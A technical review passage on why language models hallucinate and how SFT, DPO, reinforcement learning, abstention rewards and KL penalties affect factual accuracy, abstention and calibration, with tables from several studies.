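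Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that are the only answer to their question, $E$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ the miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

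If $s$ is 20% and each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples must give false birthdays at least 8% of the time, and one trained on a billion must do so at least 19% of the time. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about $s$, so the bound can't be much higher.

The miscalibration term connects this result to forward KL. Suppose a model gives its likelier statements, taken together, more probability than they have in real text. Scaling that probability down would lower the likelihood loss, so training that minimises the loss drives $\delta$ towards zero. A model that only recited the 1,000 birthday statements would never state a falsehood, but it would give no probability to the 20% of statements that are new, which would make forward KL infinite. Reverse KL would instead penalise the falsehoods, because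 accurate text never contains them. It can't be computed here, though, since the data don't show which unseen statements are true. In this setting, covering causes hallucination, whereas premise 3 attributes it to committing.

The bound doesn't explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules, or why it would invent article titles, because real titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause of invented references. The bound also concerns calibrated models, and further training can change a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

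### Fine-tuning on answers the model did not know

An SFT dataset might contain a correct biography of an obscure person about whom the base model knows nothing. Fine-tuning still trains the model to produce those details. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model can lower its loss on such examples by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. It then makes what they call a "blind guess", which ignores the details of the question, and does the same with unfamiliar questions after training.

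They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

In a second test, Kang and colleagues trained models on trivia questions with three versions of the answers. The model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. The third model's training data had the same number of "I don't know" answers, but placed at random, and its behaviour did not depend on how familiar a question was. All three models learned by SFT, so the differences came from the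 training answers to unfamiliar questions.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to real instruction data, a set of about 3,500 prompts with answers written by volunteers. They split each answer into single claims and tested the base model, Qwen3-4B, on the factual ones. Another model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

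They then trained three models on the same prompts. Each training set had 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, and the sets differed only in the share of factual claims in the answers that were known. The table shows the results when the models wrote biographies of 500 people. A separate model compared each claim with Wikipedia, and the numbers of unsupported claims can be calculated from the other columns.

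| Known claims in training | Abstentions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Compared with the half-and-half set, training on known claims alone cut false claims by more than half, but it also cut true ones by more than a third. Much of the change came from the model abstaining. Every training set had the same number of abstentions, so the other examples must have determined whether the model abstained. A likely explanation is that "I don't know" signals missing knowledge only when the other training answers contain no unknown facts. If they do contain unknown facts, the phrase no longer depends on what the model knows, as in the random version of the trivia test.

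The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the average number of claims per training answer also varied, from 12.6 to 16.5. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on unknown facts raises hallucination most when a whole type of knowledge is new to the model. Even a small amount of such data then markedly raises it, including on unrelated questions.

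More examples don't seem to solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on Tülu 3's much larger SFT dataset, 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT on the small one. Training the model on its own answers didn't help either, with 34.0% of claims supported. Those answers include claims the model made up, though they should otherwise stay within what it knows.

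### Facts lost during fine-tuning

SFT can also make a model wrong about things it used to get right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it reliably answered correctly and 8,000 it never did. Its accuracy on other questions it had known rose to 93% while it learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the new facts. When they left out the unknown questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

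Kaplan and colleagues tested whether SFT merely teaches the model to answer regardless of what it knows, in which case the names in the new facts shouldn't matter. They invented facts about entities with plausible names, such as a made-up city called Bergadena, and about entities with random identifiers. With plausible names, the model forgot more as the number of new facts grew, but with random identifiers it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The model seems to confuse new facts with old ones about similar names, so after learning that Bergadena is in Greece it makes mistakes about Milan. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' account, which concerns questions that the model could never answer.

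A KL penalty prevented most of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues took a snapshot of the model after one pass through the known questions and penalised later departures from its token probabilities. The penalty was a forward KL from the snapshot to the model being trained, and the rest of the objective was still imitation. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the fall was 1.7 points with the penalty and 7.4 without it. Freezing everything except the model's attention layers also protected old facts without a KL term, but it stopped the model from learning new ones.

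### When guessing beats abstaining

On May 11, 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The bound explains why a base model might invent a birthday, but further training could have taught the model to say that it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of scoring models discourage that answer.

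Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then scores $p$ on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. This holds even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and that abstaining still scores 0. The average score for answering is then

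$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance earns nothing, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

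*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. It argues that developers who want high scores on these tests will train models that guess. It proves that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but doesn't measure how much benchmarks influence training. In RLVR, right-or-wrong scoring is the training signal itself, so the argument doesn't depend on the influence of benchmarks.

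The strength of the KL penalty determines how much this reward changes a model's behavior. Suppose that 20% of a model's guesses on some group of questions are right, and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of guessing over abstaining by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 1.5 at β = 0.5 and about 150 at β = 0.04. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, a guess earns −2.2 on average, and the odds of guessing fall at every β. A forward-KL penalty would change the size of these shifts, but guessing would still become more likely under the first reward and less likely under the second.

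Kang and colleagues had already shown the effect of the reward in two runs, both using PPO. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. Abstaining scored −3 in the first run and 0 in the second. A random choice among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards random guesses and the second towards abstaining.

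In RLHF, the reward model may also lack the facts needed to judge an answer. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true, and if all were wrong, it gave them low scores. Overrating unfamiliar answers is more harmful because it rewards the language model for inventing details. Training with reward models that avoided such overrating made long answers more factual than either SFT or reinforcement learning with ordinary reward models did.

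### Mathematics problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how right-or-wrong rewards affect a model's willingness to abstain. They trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. But all the problems in the standard training set had answers, so that reply never earned a reward.

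They also had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems to make them unsolvable, mostly by removing essential information or making it vague. In one, "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" became "the set of some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 87% were in fact unanswerable. In a second set of runs, altered problems replaced 10% of the training data, and the model received a reward of 1 for abstaining on them and 0 for any other reply.

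The table compares the two kinds of training. The first two columns give the share of 246 human-checked unanswerable problems on which each model abstained. SelfAware consists of factual questions with no known answer. The accuracy columns give the unweighted average across five tests of ordinary mathematics problems.

| Model | Abstains, standard | Abstains, 10% mix | SelfAware, standard | SelfAware, 10% mix | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, 10% mix |
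|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

After standard reinforcement learning, the models almost never abstained on unanswerable mathematics, but they had seldom abstained before it either. Song and colleagues report starting abstention rates between 0% and 20%, averaged over the three unanswerable tests. On one of these tests, a set of word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

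Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding abstention on them raised three of the models' abstention rates to between 73% and 90%. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, with the largest losses on AMC 23, which has only 40 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 10 points on AMC 23 and barely learned to abstain. Its abstention rate reached about 90% across the unanswerable tests only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

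These results support the part of premise 3 about rewards, since training that never rewards "I don't know" nearly eliminates that answer. They also show that PPO can teach a model to abstain when the data and the reward favor abstaining. It is less clear how well the models learned to judge their own knowledge. Training on mathematics alone made two of them abstain on 94% and 99% of the factual questions in SelfAware. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the tests cannot show whether the models also started abstaining on factual questions they could have answered.

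### What the KL penalty protects

Many recent reinforcement learning methods drop the KL penalty because it limits how much a model's reasoning can improve. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what else changes when the penalty is removed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on MATH and two sets of factual questions. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and their version of SelfAware tests both factual knowledge and the recognition of unanswerable questions. They also measured ECE on TruthfulQA, using the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. In runs with a KL penalty, its weight was 0.04.

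| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| GRPO, reverse-KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| GRPO, skewed reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |

Without a penalty, the model gained 20 points in mathematics and lost 14 on TruthfulQA. The reverse-KL penalty prevented nearly all of that loss but halved the gain in mathematics. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and with a 7-billion-parameter model. That model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.4% to 41.2% without the penalty and was 57.6% with it.

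The last row of the table makes it unlikely that the model with the penalty stayed truthful only because it learned less. The skewed penalty compares the trained model with a mixture of 80% its own probabilities and 20% the reference model's. Under ordinary reverse KL, the penalty for a token that the reference model rarely produces can grow without limit, but under the skewed version it can't exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. This left the model free to adopt new ways of reasoning, and it gained almost as much in mathematics as with no penalty while losing only 2.4 points on TruthfulQA.

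The reverse-KL penalty prevented confident errors in these experiments, although premise 3 suggests it would cause them, since reverse KL is the mode-seeking direction. Reward training without a penalty has no reweighted reference model to match, so premise 1 applies least to the runs that lost the most truthfulness. Li and colleagues didn't try a forward-KL penalty, but Kaplan and colleagues used one in SFT, and it protected old facts too. Staying close to an earlier model seems to help with either direction of KL.

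Li and colleagues also looked at where the damage comes from. GRPO rewards or punishes every token of a reply equally, whether or not that token contributed to the result. They trained one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, both with no penalty.

Training on correct answers alone reduced the TruthfulQA score to 37.9%. It reinforced bad reasoning that happened to reach the right result, and the model became overconfident, much as premise 3 describes. Training on wrong answers alone reduced the score more, to 31%, and raised ECE to 0.242, compared with 0.19 for correct answers alone, but this model became less confident, even when it was right. Li and colleagues think that punishing whole replies also weakened the correct steps and the knowledge in them, so part of the harm comes from forgetting, which doesn't require probability to concentrate on one answer.

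### Published models, stage by stage

Becker and colleagues tested whether reward training itself causes hallucination, using the three public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the model whose safety scores mostly got worse after SFT. If it does, the model should hallucinate more after DPO and reinforcement learning than after SFT. They used the same 500 biographies and WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

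| Stage | Abstentions, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

Between SFT and the end of training, the number of unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 10,500 to about 4,500, and the number of supported ones rose slightly. The model also abstained far more often, whereas the models trained by Song and colleagues almost stopped abstaining. Results on WildHalu changed little. The table shows that a model can become more reliable about facts over training that includes both DPO and reinforcement learning, but not that either method improves factuality in general, because the data and rewards differed from stage to stage.

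For most widely used models, outsiders can't make even this comparison. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B did better on the biographies than any model Becker and colleagues trained from the same base, with 60.5% of claims supported and 243 abstentions. Alibaba hasn't released its data mixture or intermediate checkpoints, so the improvement could come from any stage. The same problem affects claims about the leading commercial models. Song and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but without the full training recipe, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reward, the data or a missing penalty.

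### Rewards for abstaining

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, the obvious remedy is to reward abstaining more than a wrong answer. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" scored $r$, which they varied. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$, the break-even confidence in the table. The other columns give percentages of the test questions.

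| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 | 6 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so abstaining for a reward of −0.5 is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained at that reward. Granite's accuracy before training was about 47%. When the reward for abstaining is 0.3, a model with that accuracy and no way to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gets the highest expected reward by never answering, which Granite learned to do.

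Qwen3-4B was right 67.5% of the time before training. At a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the questions, but correct answers also fell, to 48%. The model got 82% of the questions it answered right, so it had learned to abstain on the harder ones. At a reward of 0, it got 67% of its answers right, no better than before, so the questions it skipped were apparently no harder than the rest. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

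The method failed on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model produces, and after training the model never abstained and answered 34% of problems incorrectly. With an earlier SFT stage that used "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions, the model abstained on 39% of problems and answered 26% incorrectly. But it solved only 35%, compared with 66% without the SFT stage.

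In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) explain how the same difficulty weakens the threshold rule. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a rescaled version of that rule, in which a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. From each reply's reward, their algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other replies to the same question. If the model gives eight answers and two are right, each right answer scores 0.86 above the average of the others and each wrong one 0.29 below it, whatever $t$ is. Changing $t$ shifts all eight rewards by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the shift. The penalty for errors therefore affects training only when at least one of the eight replies is an abstention.

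Their earlier experiments contain the most direct test of Kalai and colleagues' argument. They trained models with either the threshold reward or a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, then scored both by the threshold rule at $t = 0.60$ and $t = 0.80$. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.034 with the threshold reward and about −0.133 with the 0/1 reward. The threshold reward also produced higher scores in the other five combinations of model and dataset. But a model that always abstains scores 0, and the model trained with the threshold reward scored below that in five of the six combinations.

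In their main experiments, Terven and colleagues compared further training of the model with using a separate selector. The selector is another trained copy of the model that estimates how likely an answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is below the threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and the table shows the TriviaQA results averaged over both.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those | Average score |
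|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Original model's own confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more careful, but it ended up little better than a model that never answers. Results varied between training runs, and the researchers couldn't show that any reinforcement learning variant was better than another. The selector did best, but it too scored slightly below 0 on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, and a longer run might do better.

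The selector's success suggests that the model has information about its own reliability that its answers don't reflect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something similar for unanswerable questions in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first token, its internal preference for answering over abstaining was usually lower when the question had no answer, but the model still favoured answering on 27% of those questions. A small classifier using the activity of the components behind this preference chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

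## Calibration of output probabilities across training methods

According to premise 3, training on scores concentrates probability on one answer whether or not it is right. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can test this by measuring its calibration. The results mostly support the premise for preference and reward training. But imitation training can also make a model overconfident, and much of the error after reward training is an error of scale that a single correction can remove.

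### Measuring calibration

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's $N$ answers by confidence into $M$ groups called bins, usually ten. With $B_m$ as the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 55% confidence, of which 22 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

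Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how one draws the bins. A model can also reach an ECE of zero without helping to find errors. In the example, 70 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that gave every answer 70% confidence would have an ECE of zero.

Many papers also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates them all can keep the same AUROC while its expected calibration error (ECE) gets much worse.

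A model's confidence can be in the next token or in the answer as a whole. A model is calibrated on tokens if the tokens it predicts with 70% probability are the next token 70% of the time. That is enough for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. But a model asked for the capital of France can reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or something longer. If it gives ten such wordings a probability of 8% each, it is 80% sure of Paris, although no single reply has a probability above 8%.

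In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure semantic calibration, the calibration of meanings. They draw 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and group the replies that give the same answer. They take the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group's answer is right.

### Why likelihood training calibrates

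Likelihood training never mentions confidence, yet it tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on only 60% of them. If it lowered its leading answer to 60% on all of these questions and raised the others in proportion, its average loss would fall by

$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

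Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that training finds any improvement the network can easily learn.

For calibration of meanings, the adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to produce an answer with a given meaning. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change its probabilities from the first token. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for likelihood-trained models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models that reason at length first or that have gone through preference or reward training.

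In more than 650 experiments on models from four families, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were generally well calibrated on trivia and mathematics. Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as far larger ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one Mistral family, the base model and its SFT version were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

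The proof applies to the questions the model trained on, or similar ones. Likelihood training matches a model's probabilities to the frequencies in its data, and those frequencies may be wrong for other questions.

### Why rewards sharpen

Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is right on 60% of them, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now let reward training give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering A earns 0.6 on average and answering B earns 0.4. With β at 0.1, the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives A the probability

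$$\pi_\star(A) = \frac{0.6\,e^{0.6/0.1}}{0.6\,e^{0.6/0.1} + 0.4\,e^{0.4/0.1}} \approx 0.92$$

A is still right only 60% of the time, so the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.32. But the model has improved by the measure that training uses. Its sampled answers are now right 58% of the time instead of 52%, because it picks the weaker answer less often.

DPO sharpens more, for a different reason. Suppose every training pair for these questions consists of A and B, with the right answer as the chosen reply. A then wins 60% of the pairs, and the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta[g(A) - g(B)]) = 0.6$. At that point DPO's implied prediction of which answer will win is perfectly calibrated, but to reach it the model has to multiply the odds of A over B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, or about 58 at β = 0.1. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the general point that DPO fits the probability that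 one reply beats another, which differs from the probability of giving that reply.

The table shows the probability that the best possible model for each objective assigns to A. The forward-KL column uses the formula for a reversed penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues derived.

| β | Reward with reverse-KL penalty | Reward with forward-KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
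| 0.5 | 69.1% | 68.6% | 77.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 85.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 91.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98.1% | over 99.99% |

The forward-KL penalty leaves the model less certain than the reverse-KL penalty does at every β, but both allow overconfidence, and β matters far more than the direction of the penalty. This fits the f-DPO runs, in which calibration worsened less at larger β, and the CARE-RFT runs, in which a reverse-KL penalty prevented most of the rise in ECE.

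With no penalty, the best model in this example always answers A. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a general proof that maximising a right-or-wrong reward, with nothing to preserve variety, puts all the probability on one reply. Dymetman's analysis shows that this claim is too strong when several replies are fully correct. The claim holds in cases like this one, where the model is unsure and one answer has the best odds, which is when doubt would have been useful.

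### One model trained three ways

Xie, Liu and Yao came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, on the same 35,000 examples from seven tests. On the four multiple-choice and classification tests, they used the probability of the model's chosen label as its confidence. On the other three, which cover school mathematics and trivia with and without reference documents, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included examples of this yes-or-no question.

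| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both ECE and AUROC by a wide margin. The abstract says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the averages show this only for DPO's AUROC. ECE fell under both methods, which is an improvement, and GRPO's AUROC hardly changed.

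Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. If a model is almost always about 100% confident, each additional correct answer narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, even if the model is no better at judging whether its answers are right. This could explain most of GRPO's average improvement, but it doesn't explain the results on trivia without documents. On those questions, accuracy rose by 0.2 points under GRPO and fell by 0.9 under DPO, while ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.191 and 0.172, respectively.

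After GRPO, the less confident half of the trivia answers had an average confidence of almost 0% but were right 24% of the time, while the more confident half had an average confidence of 99% but were right 85% of the time. GRPO had left the model too confident when predicting either failure or success, but had improved the threshold at which it switched from "No" to "Yes". After SFT, the two halves had average confidences of 26% and 83%, and were right 19% and 86% of the time.

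GRPO's pattern matches the example with A and B. A model that gets a reward of 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" does best by always giving the more likely answer. The KL weight in this run was 0.001, too small to prevent this. SFT maximized the likelihood of the same yes-or-no labels, which teaches the model to say "Yes" as often as "Yes" is true.

In a further test, the model looked up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 25% to 31% in the original model, because few of its confidence scores lay between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

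The experiment is a limited test of premise 3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results show that SFT can repair such a model but are little evidence of what each method would do to a base model. The nominally identical data also gave the methods different information. For mathematics and trivia, DPO's rejected reply was an empty string, which teaches the model to prefer answering over not answering but not which answers are right. All seven tests also supplied training examples, so SFT was tested under conditions where, according to the theory, it should calibrate the model.

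### Confident errors in released models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found none that reported calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included it, and showed that RLHF had made calibration worse. Outsiders therefore have to measure calibration themselves for most released models, and they need open weights to do so.

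Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. They asked each model 22,267 trivia questions, using greedy decoding, and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Two annotators checked 500 of these and confirmed that 493 were wrong. The shares of confident answers in the table are calculated from the counts of right and wrong ones.

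| Model | Confident wrong answers, base | Tuned | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Tuned | ECE, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

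The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of that rise is harmless, because the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers and most of the additional ones were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong, a fairer measure, rose by a factor of about 3 to 10.

The geometric mean is an average per token, so if a four-token answer just reaches 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.95⁴, or 81%. A calibrated model could therefore be wrong on more than 5% of such answers. The 23% to 26% for three of the tuned models is harder to explain this way than the 11% for the other two.

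Chat formatting could also raise a model's confidence, since tuned models are trained with special markers around each message. Huang and colleagues tested this on three model families by giving the tuned models a question without the markers.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

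Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the training itself has an effect. Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These reductions don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The prompts also differed in that the base models saw two worked examples before the question, while the tuned models with the bare prompt saw none.

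The two tables give different counts of confident errors, although both cover 22,267 questions. Qwen3-8B goes from 50 to 1,768 in one, a 35-fold increase, and from 92 to 924 in the other, a 10-fold increase. Mistral's numbers differ too. The paper's main comparison shows that tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in all five families, but its breakdown by dataset shows that tuning raises accuracy. Confident errors increase several times over in every version, but the exact factors deserve little weight.

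### Which stage adds the confidence

Huang and colleagues also followed two open model families through their training stages. These were Tülu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and Zephyr, a chat model made by training Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. They measured the entropy of each answer's first token as well, because it does not depend on the answer's length.

| Stage | Tülu 3: confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong | First-token entropy (nats) | Mistral: confident errors | First-token entropy (nats) |
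|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 186 | 3.15 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 13 | 1.98 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 655 | 0.70 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | – | – |

In Tülu 3, the number of confident errors rose at every training stage. DPO added the most, 363, but SFT had the largest proportional effect, quadrupling the base model's count. The rise therefore began with SFT, which trains the model to imitate examples, although under premise 3 training with scores is the cause. DPO and RLVR continued the rise, on different data and starting from a model that was already more confident.

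Mistral's dip after SFT is mostly due to answer length. The SFT model answered in full sentences of about ten tokens, where ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many alternatives and lower the average probability. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, compared with the base model's 1,341. The SFT model's first-token entropy had already fallen by more than a third.

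In a last experiment from the same paper, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training and 1,630 after one pass through the pairs, so moderate DPO had almost no effect. After eight passes it made 2,409, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a version of the loss that stops rewarding a wider margin past a ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

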